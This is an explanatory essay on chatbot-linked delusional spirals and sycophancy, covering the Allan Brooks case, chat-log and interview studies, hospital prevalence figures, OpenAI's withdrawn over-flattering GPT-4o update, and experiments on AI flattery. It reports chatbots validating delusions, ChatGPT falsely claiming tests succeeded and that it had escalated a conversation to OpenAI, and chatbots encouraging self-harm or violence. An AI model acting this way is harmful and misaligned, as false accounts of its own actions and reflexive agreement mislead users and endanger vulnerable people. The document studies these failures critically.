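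Brooks kept asking for proof, and ChatGPT reported that simulations had worked. A language model can write that a test succeeded when no test was run, because a success is a plausible next event in a story about a discovery. Some real programs probably did run, since one message mentions Brooks fixing errors in code on a Windows computer, but a program can run without errors and still not do what its author thinks it does.

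One common kind of encryption relies on the fact that multiplying two prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is hard. Finding 53 and 61 from 3,233 takes longer than multiplying them, and a 1024-bit key is a number of about 309 digits. In a proper test of a method for breaking such keys, a stranger would choose two large primes, keep them secret and publish only the product. If the method found the primes, a single multiplication would prove it. A program that makes its own key, or uses a very short one, can report success even if it couldn't break the keys that protect bank accounts.

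Brooks himself raised the best reason to doubt his theory, which was that he had not finished high school. He remembers ChatGPT answering that this was "probably great" because it gave him a unique perspective. Although outsiders do occasionally see what experts have missed, this answer turned the main evidence against him into a qualification, so almost nothing about his background could count against the theory. When he asked whether he sounded delusional, ChatGPT replied "Not even remotely crazy" and added that his questions made people uncomfortable because most people are taught not to question foundations. This explanation also gave him a reason to discount anyone who disagreed.

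Adler measured how regular this pattern was. He ran more than 200 of ChatGPT's messages, all from one conversation, through classifiers that OpenAI had developed, which are programs that label text. They flagged 83% of the messages for over-validating Brooks, 86% for unwavering agreement and 91% for affirming that he was unique. The rates varied between conversations, and one would need the same figures for ordinary users to know how unusual these are. They do show that OpenAI had tools capable of noticing the problem. Adler told Nolan that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". (The conversations took place weeks after OpenAI had withdrawn an update that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic.)

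ChatGPT also made false statements about its own abilities. After Brooks had stopped believing in the mathematics, he asked it to report the conversation to OpenAI. ChatGPT had no way to send such a report, but it replied that it was escalating the matter, had submitted "multiple critical flags" and that people at OpenAI would review the session. When he told it to prove this, it described the same imaginary procedure in more detail.

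Adler had spent four years at OpenAI and knew how these systems worked, but he found the messages so convincing that he wrote to ask whether the company had added the feature after he left. OpenAI confirmed that it had not. His doubt was reasonable, since the company could plausibly have made such a change. However, he could ask somebody who knew the answer, while Brooks at that point had mostly ChatGPT and an automated support inbox.

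The complaint treats ChatGPT's apology for reinforcing "a narrative that felt airtight" as an acknowledgement of manipulation by both ChatGPT and OpenAI. The apology is weak evidence, for the same reason that Charlotte's confession was. Brooks was accusing the chatbot, and an apology is a likely reply to an accusation. ChatGPT's description is credible mainly because it fits the log.

### Experiments on detail and confidence

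People trust longer answers more even when they are not in a crisis. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, along with its explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, people were better at judging whether the answers were correct.

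ChatGPT's replies to Brooks were long, with headings, lists and bold type. If length alone raises confidence, each request for reassurance could have strengthened his belief just by bringing another long reply. This extrapolates from Steyvers's study, whose participants judged separate answers to questions in which they had no personal stake.

A moderately confident tone can be more persuasive than a very confident one. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* reports an experiment in which detailed answers written with medium confidence were associated with the largest overall changes in belief. Some of what ChatGPT wrote to Brooks fits this finding. It introduced an enormous claim with "If we're right in even a partial sense", which sounds like the caution of a careful scientist.

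Signs of expertise can also impress people when they are irrelevant to the answer, as the expert-sounding "thinking" did in the experiment by Cox and colleagues. These experiments make it unsurprising that an intelligent person without mathematical training would take ChatGPT for an expert, though none of them shows that such features can produce a delusion.

### Why asking the chatbot to check itself fails

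On 13 May Brooks asked ChatGPT whether it was stuck in a "role playing loop" and the discovery existed only inside the conversation. It answered that it was not role-playing, and as evidence it claimed that he had cracked 1024-bit keys and solved problems that most researchers never touch. But these claims came from the same conversation he was questioning. The model was continuing a text that already contained hundreds of pages about a successful discovery, and the most plausible continuation was one in which the discovery was real.

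Six days later Brooks wrote that his brother thought he was in some sort of mania. ChatGPT replied that his brother had not been there for the whole process and could not see what Brooks had seen. It listed Brooks's requests for peer review, verification and expert opinion among its reasons for saying he was not deluded. So each attempt to check the belief added to the evidence ChatGPT could cite for it.

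A check is useful only to the extent that it would come out differently if the idea were false. Suppose that a chatbot deep in such a conversation reassures its user 99 times in 100 when his idea is true and 95 times in 100 when it is false. Each reassurance should then multiply the odds that the idea is true by

0.99 / 0.95 ≈ 1.04

If the user began by giving his idea a one in 1,000 chance of being true, he should still give it about the same chance. Asking 50 times adds very little, because the later answers build on the earlier ones. Suppose that a mathematician who has never met him endorses 90 in 100 true ideas and 1 in 100 false ones. Her endorsement would multiply the odds by 90 and raise the chance from one in 1,000 to about 8%, though he should still be doubtful.

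The wording of his questions weakened the check. "Do I sound crazy?" asks for a judgment of the person, and the polite answer is no. A request to find the first false step in the argument at least leaves room for a reply that points out an error.

Gemini may have helped simply because it had not read the conversation. The New York Times tested this by having Gemini and Anthropic's Claude continue Brooks's conversation from points in the middle, and both replied much as ChatGPT had. Members of the Human Line also report disturbing experiences with Gemini and Claude. A second chatbot is therefore a better check when the user starts a new conversation and describes the claim neutrally than when he pastes in the whole history. Even in a new conversation, two models trained on similar text can make the same mistake.

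An outside expert doesn't have this weakness, but Brooks could not get one to answer. Busy people ignore emails from strangers who claim to have broken encryption, and their silence could mean either that the claim is nonsense or that the discovery is so alarming that nobody dares to reply. His brother was not an encryption expert and had not read the conversations, but he could see what mattered, which was their effect on Brooks.

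### Anthony Tan and Micky Small

Anthony Tan might have seemed much better protected than Brooks, because he had founded a technology company, followed AI safety since university and written his master's thesis on how people become attached to AI companions. In *Surviving AI Psychosis*, Tan recalls that he began discussing philosophy with ChatGPT in September 2024. He wanted to make AI follow human values by writing a moral framework that people and machines could share. ChatGPT praised each connection he made, from game theory to indigenous knowledge, and he came away from the sessions feeling "chosen and brilliant". By December he believed that everything was conscious, including litter, and that he might be living in a simulation. He spent about three weeks in a psychiatric ward, where he mistook a robotic therapy cat for a hostile AI.

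His knowledge may even have helped the theory grow, because it gave him a real and important problem to work on. He had heard of Sewell Setzer, a teenager who killed himself after long use of Character.AI, but he did not connect that story with his own conversations because they seemed intellectual to him rather than emotional. He told friends about the project without much detail because he wanted to perfect it first, but friends got him to hospital.

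Tan talked to ChatGPT for one or two hours a day, far less than Brooks did, and he acknowledges other causes. He had exams coming and a crush on a friend, had not slept for several days, and had taken cannabis to help him sleep. He had also had a similar but milder breakdown before. He still argues that ChatGPT was central, because it had been reshaping his beliefs for months and his delusions took their content from the conversations. The months of validation are a reasonable ground for suspicion, but the content of the delusions is weaker evidence. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist whom Tan cites, points out that people with psychosis thought the CIA was watching them in the 1950s and that the television was sending them secret messages in the 1990s. Sakata calls prolonged AI use a trigger of psychosis, not its cause. Tan's account comes from memory, and part of it covers a period when, others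 later told him, he did not sleep for two weeks.

Micky Small's belief was much easier to test than Tan's or Brooks's. ChatGPT had told Small, a 54-year-old writer in Los Angeles, that she would meet her soulmate. In April 2025 she went to the beach for a sunset date with Aven, supposedly another local writer, but nobody came. "I was flipping out," she says in CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*, published about a year later.

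ChatGPT could reassure Brooks about his theory whenever he asked, but Small could check its prediction that she would meet someone on a beach by going there. The person did not appear, but this did not settle the matter for Small, who asked the same chatbot what had gone wrong. NPR reported that it named a second time and place, a bookshop in Los Angeles, and that she went there too.

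## Chat logs and interviews from people who lost touch with reality

Brooks, Tan and Small each spent weeks or months believing something false that ChatGPT had encouraged. Researchers call such an episode a delusional spiral, a long series of conversations in which a user and a chatbot build up a false belief together. The term is not a diagnosis. Psychiatrists define a delusion more strictly, as a belief that does not change in the face of conflicting evidence. Brooks gave up his theory soon after Gemini dismissed it, so his belief might not have met that definition.

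*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the logs of 19 people who reported that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The Stanford-led team presented the paper at FAccT, a computer science conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Some users answered a survey that the team advertised between September 2025 and January 2026. Others sent their logs through the Human Line, the support group that Brooks helped found, and some had already told their stories to journalists.

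All 19 users showed signs of delusions because the team excluded logs without such signs. Nine logs included a pseudoscientific theory, and nine included discussions of whether AI is sentient. One user claimed to have invented faster-than-light travel, and the chatbot compared the user to Einstein. Another began by asking for career advice and ended up planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. A third fell in love with a character from a screenplay they were writing with the chatbot. One user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

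Two of the 19 users account for almost half of all the messages, while the shortest log has 125. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually OpenAI's GPT-4o (81%), so the results are much stronger evidence about that model than about chatbots in general.

### How the researchers labelled the messages

There were too many messages to label by hand. The researchers read samples from the logs and drew up 28 codes, or labels, each with a description and examples. The codes fall into five categories: sycophancy, delusional content, romantic or friendly attachment, mental health, and harm to oneself or others. Some apply to the chatbot's messages, such as a claim to have feelings, and some to the user's, such as a statement that the chatbot is a person.

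A version of Google's Gemini 3 then read each message together with the three before it and scored how well each code fitted on a scale from 0 to 10. Most codes counted as present at a score of 7 or higher, but the codes about harm and a few others required at least 9.

To check the model, team members labelled 560 messages without seeing its answers, with three people labelling each message. The model agreed with the human majority 77.9% of the time, but a program that never applied any label would have agreed 66% of the time.

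Half of these messages were a random sample, which gives a better idea of how the errors affect the overall rates. The model applied the label in question to 49 of the 280 random messages, and the human majority to only 25. Averaged over all the labels, the model may have applied them about twice as often as people would have. Agreement varied widely by label. The human majority agreed with the model in 13 of the 14 cases where it labeled a chatbot as claiming to be sentient, but in only 4 of the 13 where it labeled a chatbot as giving the user or the conversation some grand significance. The human raters hardly agreed with one another on that second label either.

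### What the chatbots wrote

On average across the users, the chatbot claimed or implied that it was conscious or had feelings in 21.2% of its messages, which is one of the more reliable figures. It gave praise or encouragement in 65% of messages. The model also labeled 37.5% of messages as giving the user's ideas grand significance, but that figure is probably too high, given how often the raters rejected that label.

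Chatbots often restated a user's idea, expanded it and called it important. When one user said that being unable to feel stillness might keep an AI from being sentient, the chatbot called this "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy".

Moore and colleagues report that more than 70% of chatbot messages were sycophantic in some way. But their category includes summarising what the user has just said, which therapists also do. They also had no logs from ordinary users to compare, so we can't tell from this figure whether these people received more flattery than usual. The model that labelled the messages marked only 2.7% of the chatbots' messages as dismissing evidence against the user's belief. If that is roughly right, the chatbots seldom had to argue anyone out of an objection and mostly offered approval.

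Fifteen of the 19 users sent at least five messages that the model labelled romantic. After such a message, the odds that the chatbot would express romantic interest within the next three messages were 7.4 times their usual level, and the odds that it would claim to be sentient were 3.9 times as high as usual. The chatbot may simply have accepted the role offered to it, as LaMDA did with Lemoine. The ratios are also high partly because one love scene usually contains several romantic messages.

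The researchers also asked which messages went with longer conversations. For each label they fitted the equation

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (label present) + β₂ × (share of conversation completed) + error

At the same relative point in a conversation, the expected number of remaining messages is e^β₁ times as large after a message with the label as after one without it. This ratio was more than 2 for romantic messages, whether from the user or the chatbot. If an unromantic message halfway through a conversation typically had 50 more after it, a romantic one at the same point would have over 100. The ratio was above 1.5 for messages in which the chatbot claimed to be sentient.

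Moore and colleagues suspect that such messages keep people talking, and they conclude that relationship themes "promoted" very long conversations. The equation cannot establish this because it does not compare conversations by the same user. If one user had thousand-message romances with a chatbot and another asked it for recipes in ten-message conversations, the equation would link romance to length even if no declaration of love had prolonged a conversation. Researchers could test this by varying how a chatbot responds to affection and measuring when people stop talking to it.

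Two researchers read every message the model had flagged for suicide or violence. They confirmed that 69 of 81 expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and that 82 of 133 expressed violent thoughts toward others. After the suicidal or self-harm messages, the chatbot acknowledged the user's feelings in 66.2% of cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%. In 9.9% it encouraged or assisted self-harm. After the violent messages, it discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in 33.3%.

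The last figure, though alarming, depends on one of the least reliable labels. When the team checked ten messages that the model had labelled as encouraging violence, a majority of the human reviewers agreed on only three. The label may be more accurate directly after a real threat than elsewhere in the logs, but nobody has reported testing that. Only two users wrote five or more of the violent messages, so the percentage is based on a handful of conversations. In one clear example, a user wanted to kill people at an AI company that he thought had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and then, if he still wanted to "burn them", do it with her at his side.

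### What nine people said afterwards

For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people about such episodes for 60 to 90 minutes each. Moore's team says that many participants in its log study also gave interviews and that their accounts matched their logs. The logs are therefore a useful check on memory, but because the studies overlap, they do not independently confirm each other.

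The participants often started using the chatbot for practical reasons, such as creative work or getting more done. One described using it as a resource tool, which eventually turned into "some emotional venting". Others moved into role-play or began developing an ambitious theory with it, on topics such as quantum physics, metaphysics and cryptography. Several people came to believe that the chatbot was sentient, and some developed romantic attachments they had not been looking for.

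Praise sometimes went together with what the researchers call "intellectual authority". A user who sees the chatbot as an expert will also see its praise as an expert's judgment, as Brooks did. Some participants then publicised work they had done with the chatbot, contacted outsiders or pursued patents. Participants also described lost sleep, lost money and strained relationships, and some had rejected their families' concerns. One believed that the Tao was speaking directly to them and that they had a job to do.

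Afterwards, they differ in where they put the blame. In the project's poster, *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (2026), one participant accuses the chatbot of "planting seeds of grandiosity". Another says it plays on what a person strives for most, "discovery and visibility and validation". Others speak of a midlife crisis or say "I was just wrong". The first statement clearly expresses felt manipulation, a person's own sense of having been manipulated. The person who said "I was just wrong" didn't express this, but may have changed their beliefs just as much.

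Some people kept using chatbots despite their regret. One participant would not stop because "I'm too productive with them". Another tried to get the chatbot to help analyse the spiral, which is risky for the same reason as Brooks's requests for reality checks. A user in the log study forgave the chatbot in writing, reasoning that it hadn't known it was lying and that a true friend would not leave after one fight.

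By 8 April 2026 the team had fifteen participants, but its published findings cover only the first nine. They all came from an online community for people who had been through such spirals. Members of a community like this read one another's stories and may come to describe their own in similar terms, so the accounts could have grown more alike after the spirals ended. People whose spirals ended quickly, who are too ill to take part or who see nothing wrong would be unlikely to join.

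### Users who value their chatbot's persona

Some of the people who see nothing wrong post online about what their chatbots have become. Adele Lopez, in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), collected examples of what she calls spiral personas. These are characters that appear in long conversations, claim to be sentient and write mystically about spirals. Users post texts, known as seeds or spores, which other people can paste into a chatbot to produce a similar character. (The name has nothing to do with the term "delusional spiral", though the same user can have both.)

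A text that leads chatbots to encourage copying it, and users to copy it, will spread whether or not its claims are true. Lopez therefore compares some personas to parasites. In the comments on *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, she says that she uses the word only when the persona also harms the user, and that she does not object to someone simply being friends with an AI. However, she could not honestly write that most cases were harmless. She thinks many of these users feel energised and hopeful, and act for the persona partly because it has inflated their sense of importance.

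Several readers disputed the comparison to parasites. One argued that people who believe a persona is sentient may be trying to help a fellow being in a precarious position. This reader said that such help would be misguided altruism if the belief is false, but that hosts do not normally volunteer for parasites. Another wrote that adults are entitled to campaign for AI rights and that it is a good sign when personas ask for friendship and cooperation. Lopez replied that neither consent nor altruism shows that a persona is harmless, since a parasite could work by changing what its host wants.

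A user's contentment could in principle be a symptom, but this makes the theory hard to test, because nothing she says about being content can then count as evidence against it. Independent signs of harm, such as lost sleep, debts or an abandoned job, would be more informative than her approval of the persona or Lopez's disapproval. If those parts of her life are intact, it is hard to call the persona a parasite, though it may still have misled her about whether it is conscious.

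Someone may recognize that an episode was abnormal and still reject the medical explanation for it. A commenter who had set out to study personas described an episode lasting from April to about late June. The commenter felt "practically high", ate little, had grandiose delusions and felt connected to the AI directly through the brain, but considered this a trance rather than ordinary psychosis. Another reader replied that these were all textbook symptoms of mania, as was the conviction that nobody had ever experienced anything like it, and urged the commenter to see a psychologist.

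Lopez had recorded 115 cases on Reddit and guessed that the total was between about 2,000 and tens of thousands. She said she was not very organised about collecting data, and no one can tell from public posts alone how many of these people were harmed.

### How common such episodes are

None of these samples can give a rate, because the researchers looked for people who already had the experience. A rate requires a defined population to count in. OpenAI used its own customers. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's Responses in Sensitive Conversations*, published in October 2025, it estimated that about 0.07% of people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their messages. With 800 million weekly users, roughly the number OpenAI claimed at the time, that would be

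800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000 people

The estimate includes people who would have been just as ill without ChatGPT, since people with psychosis use chatbots too. It also depends on detecting rare signs of illness in text. A detector that wrongly flags one healthy user in 2,000 would flag nearly 400,000 healthy users at ChatGPT's scale. We therefore can't tell from OpenAI's published percentage how many people ChatGPT harmed.

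In *Characterizing artificial intelligence psychosis in a large medical setting* (JAMA Psychiatry, 7 October 2026), Zachary Bergson and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). They classified 28 as having psychosis linked to chatbot use. Another 28 had delusions about AI, but their records showed no evidence of chatbot use.

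A Danish team led by the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard had earlier searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients. According to Gazeta.ru's *Назван способ самолечения, ухудшающий симптомы психических расстройств* (2026), the notes mentioned chatbot use by 126 patients and suggested possible harm to 38 of them. The most common problem, in 11 patients, was worsening delusions. Harrison Dupré's *Chatbot Use Can Cause Mental Illness to Get Worse, Research Finds* reports that the team also found 32 cases of apparently constructive use, for example to ease loneliness.

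| Source | Whom they counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | ChatGPT users active in a given week | 0.07% |
| Vanderbilt | 28 patients with psychosis linked to chatbot use | 215,712 mental health patients, December 2022 to April 2026 | 0.013% |
| Denmark | 11 patients whose delusions appeared to worsen | Nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, September 2022 to June 2025 | 0.02% |

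The two hospital figures are similar, but both probably underestimate how many patients were affected. Doctors in the Danish system do not routinely ask about chatbots, according to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*, and Østergaard thinks the study found only "the tip of the iceberg". Records also miss anyone who never sought treatment. Neither figure can be applied to chatbot users in general, because psychiatric patients are much more likely than other people to develop psychosis, with or without a chatbot.

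John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, expected a wave of such patients after reading the news, but it never reached his clinic. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), he warns that press reports may omit a family history of schizophrenia or other medical background. The Vanderbilt team began its search because its clinicians had noticed more patients with delusions about AI. These impressions can both be right, since 28 cases in just over 40 months is less than one a month at a very large medical centre, and a psychiatrist elsewhere could easily see none.

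Twenty-four of the 28 Vanderbilt cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. GPT-4o's flattery may have contributed, but ChatGPT also gained many users in that period, and doctors had more reason to record such cases because they had heard more about the problem.

### Cause, trigger or amplifier

Seventeen of the 28 Vanderbilt patients (61%) were having their first episode of psychosis, compared with 29% of patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. However, the team's own classification suggests that chatbots had not made 17 previously healthy people psychotic.

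The study uses four roles that Torous and two co-authors proposed for a chatbot in someone's delusions. A catalyst sets off new symptoms, an amplifier strengthens ideas that are already distorted, a co-author helps build the delusional story, and an object is what the delusion is about. According to Kommersant's *Как прошло исследование о влиянии ИИ на психику* (2026), the chatbot was an amplifier in 18 cases, an object in six, a catalyst in three and a co-author in one. So in at least 14 of the 17 first episodes, the researchers did not think the chatbot had set off the symptoms. They had to judge this from medical notes, using a rating system that nobody has clinically validated.

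Julia Sheffield, one of the investigators, explains the high share of first episodes differently. Psychosis is confusing when it begins, and people who are "hungry for answers" may ask a chatbot what is happening to them. If so, the early symptoms lead to the conversations, which then make the symptoms worse.

Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), suggests in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* that heavy chatbot use may sometimes be an early sign of an episode rather than its cause. He gives the example of a patient who takes many showers during manic episodes. The showers are an early sign of the mania but don't cause it. Sarma also thinks a chatbot could worsen an episode or make it start sooner. He thinks a chatbot is unlikely to trigger psychosis in someone with no underlying vulnerability, but says nobody knows for sure.

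After reviewing 20 press reports, the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin concluded that chatbots can validate or amplify delusions, especially in vulnerable users, but that it is unclear whether they can cause psychosis in anyone else. He prefers the term "AI-associated delusions" because, as Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii trag un semnal de alarmă* reports, there is no evidence linking chatbots to other symptoms of psychosis, such as hallucinations or disorganised thinking.

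The best evidence that chatbot use can trigger a break with reality comes from a patient whose doctors could read her chat logs. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional whose brother had died three years earlier. After a 36-hour shift, she asked GPT-4o whether he might have left a digital trace of himself. On another sleepless night, she told it to use "magical realism energy" to help her speak to him again. It first replied that it could not replace him, but later mentioned digital resurrection tools and told her she wasn't crazy. She was admitted to a psychiatric hospital, convinced that she could communicate with him through the chatbot. Joseph Pierre, the lead author, says in Antena 3's *O tânără, cadru medical, a ajuns la psihiatrie* that the idea emerged only during that night of chatbot use.

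This ordering counts against the theory that the chatbot merely amplified an existing delusion, but it doesn't rule out that an episode was already beginning and would otherwise have centered on something else. The patient was grieving, severely sleep-deprived and taking prescribed stimulants. She had no history of psychosis, but PsyPost's *Harrowing case report details a psychotic resurrection delusion* mentions mental health problems in her family. Psychiatrists don't have to choose a single cause, since she might have stayed well if she had slept or if the chatbot had ended the conversation.

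The disagreement is about what would have happened without the chatbot. If using the chatbot was a symptom, the illness would have taken the same course. If the chatbot amplified the episode, it would otherwise have been milder or shorter. If the chatbot triggered the episode in someone already vulnerable, it would otherwise have come later or not at all. The strongest claim is that chatbots can cause psychosis in people who had no such vulnerability, and none of the evidence so far establishes this.

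Dated chat logs can help separate some of these possibilities if we also know when the symptoms began. If sleeplessness, suspicion or racing thoughts came before the heavy chatbot use, the use is more likely to be a symptom or an amplifier. If the person was sleeping and working normally until the conversations became intense, the use is more likely to be a trigger. Sarma's group at UCSF is inviting patients to share their logs so that it can compare them with what it knows about their mental health. This kind of study can better establish the order of events than the Stanford one, because Moore's team had no diagnoses or medical outcomes.

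The order of events alone does not prove cause, so researchers would also need to follow similar people who use chatbots to different degrees, and record their sleep, drug use and early symptoms before anyone fell ill. A company could also randomly give some existing users a version that challenges implausible claims or ends very long sessions, then compare the number of later crises in the two groups. Fewer crises among users given that version would show that the ordinary one had been contributing to them.

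Public health statistics are a weaker test. Suppose a region normally has 1,000 first episodes of psychosis a year and chatbots cause another ten. Random variation would typically move the annual total by about √1,000 ≈ 32, so the extra ten would be too few to detect. If the total stayed steady, we could rule out an epidemic, but we would learn very little about whether a chatbot had made any particular person ill.

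## The over-agreeable GPT-4o update and the experiments on flattery

In April 2025, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, OpenAI accidentally made it much more flattering. The company replaced the old version with the new one for a few days, then withdrew it. It could have learned a great deal about what flattery does by giving the new version to a random half of users for a few months. Without that comparison, the evidence about the new version's effects has to come from smaller experiments.

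OpenAI began releasing the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to VentureBeat (2025), users reported that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea and even supporting delusions. A post on OpenAI's own forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, quotes the line "You are divine and chosen" and calls such praise manipulation. The writer clearly felt manipulated, or saw an attempt at manipulation, but shows no sign of having believed the compliment. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

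### How approval can reward flattery

OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admits that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the company scores answers during training. It combines several reward signals, including ones for correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies.

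Suppose a woman tells ChatGPT that she is about to leave her job to sell candles and has two months' savings. In answer A, ChatGPT compliments the candles but suggests that she start by selling them at weekends, because two months is not long. In answer B, it tells her that she is brave and that most people never dare to follow their dreams. The scores below are invented.

| | Main reward signal | Share of users giving a thumbs-up |
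|---|---|---|
| **Answer A (frank)** | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| **Answer B (flattering)** | 0.60 | 0.90 |

If the thumbs count for 10% of the total score, the frank answer wins:

A: 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.69

B: 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.63

If they count for 40%, the flattering answer wins:

A: 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.66

B: 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.72

Training pushes the model toward frankness when the weight is below 25% and toward flattery when it is above, even though the users and their opinions are the same. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting a flattering chatbot. The timing of the rating also matters, because the woman presses the button that evening, three months before she knows how the candles sold.

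OpenAI has not published its real weights, but its account has the same structure. Each of the update's changes, which also included newer data and changes to memory, had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

### Why the tests missed it

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it required for a launch measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that it "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI gave more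 weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease and launched the update, a decision it later said was wrong.

The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because it measured approval. A model that has learned to win approval by sacrificing accuracy will score better on such a test. The testers had no better numbers, but they were judging whether the model behaved as it should.

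OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how it wants its models to behave, already discouraged sycophancy before the update. Steven Adler, who later studied Allan Brooks's chat log, told Fortune (2025) he found it concerning that OpenAI had released a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let concerns about a model's personality block a release, even when the ratings are good.

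The rollback removed the worst of the flattery, but ChatGPT could still be very agreeable, as it was with Brooks in May.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

The chat logs of people who had delusional spirals were full of praise, but there were no logs from ordinary users to compare them with. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues compared 11 models with human advisers. They report that, on average, the models affirmed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did.

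This figure combines three quite different tests. One used 3,027 requests for personal advice that Reddit users or professional columnists had already answered. The humans endorsed the asker's action 39% of the time. The models' rate was "48% higher", which seems to mean 48 percentage points, since the paper's chart shows the difference from the human figure. That would put the models at about 87%. The rates leave out replies that did not explicitly endorse or reject the action, which were the majority for most models.

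Another test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum called Am I the Asshole, where people describe a conflict and readers decide who was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the poster in every case, but the models cleared the poster in 51% of them. One poster had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable", according to The Decoder.

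The 51% is weaker evidence of flattery than it looks. According to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title, the models had to choose between two verdicts, so random guessing would have cleared the poster half the time. The researchers also used only posts where readers blamed the poster, so every mistake was in the poster's favour. A model that was bad at judging disputes would therefore have scored about the same as one that flattered. Adding posts where readers sided with the poster would distinguish the two, because a model that flattered would make few mistakes on those.

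In the remaining test, the models read 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. They endorsed the action in 47% of the replies that took a clear side.

Cheng's team ran these tests between March and August 2025. The newest model was GPT-5 and several others were already old, so the percentages describe chatbots that developers have mostly replaced. The evidence on newer models is mainly anecdotal. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) opens with Gemini 3 Pro calling the idea for a paper on sycophancy "strong, timely, and high-impact", though that praise may have been deserved. The paper's other example suggests a fairer check, which is to ask a chatbot whether films are getting longer and then, in a new conversation, whether they are getting shorter. If it agrees both times, it is agreeing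 with the user regardless of the facts.

### What flattery does to a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments on people in the United States. In the first, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum, where readers had again judged the poster to be in the wrong. They read an AI reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. The second experiment was similar, except that the researchers told some participants that a human had written the reply.

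In the third, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising. The table shows the average rating with the agreeing chatbot minus the average with the disagreeing one.

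| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, perhaps because they already knew the story and had an opinion about it. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants who had received the disagreeing reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the agreeing one. The researchers did not follow up to see whether participants reconciled with the other person.

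Participants rated the quality of the agreeing replies 9% to 15% higher. In the first and third experiments, they also trusted the agreeing chatbot 6% to 9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. They often described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and the preprint reports that they mentioned objectivity about as often as people who talked to the disagreeing chatbot. Most seem not to have felt manipulated, even though the chatbot changed how they saw the quarrel. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not significantly change its effect on their judgment.

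These results do not show how much of the gap came from flattery, because the other chatbot told people that they had behaved badly. If the agreeing chatbot raised the feeling of being in the right by half a point and the disagreeing one lowered it by half a point, the difference would be one point, about what the live chats produced. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral condition and explain that participants often took neutral replies as mild agreement.

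The same problem affects the ratings. It is not very surprising that people would rather hear they were right than hear they were immoral. It would be more worrying if they also preferred flattery to a tactful friend who asked how the other person saw it. Also, no one knows who was at fault in the live chats, so some of the people the chatbot reassured may have deserved the reassurance.

### Flattery and political opinions

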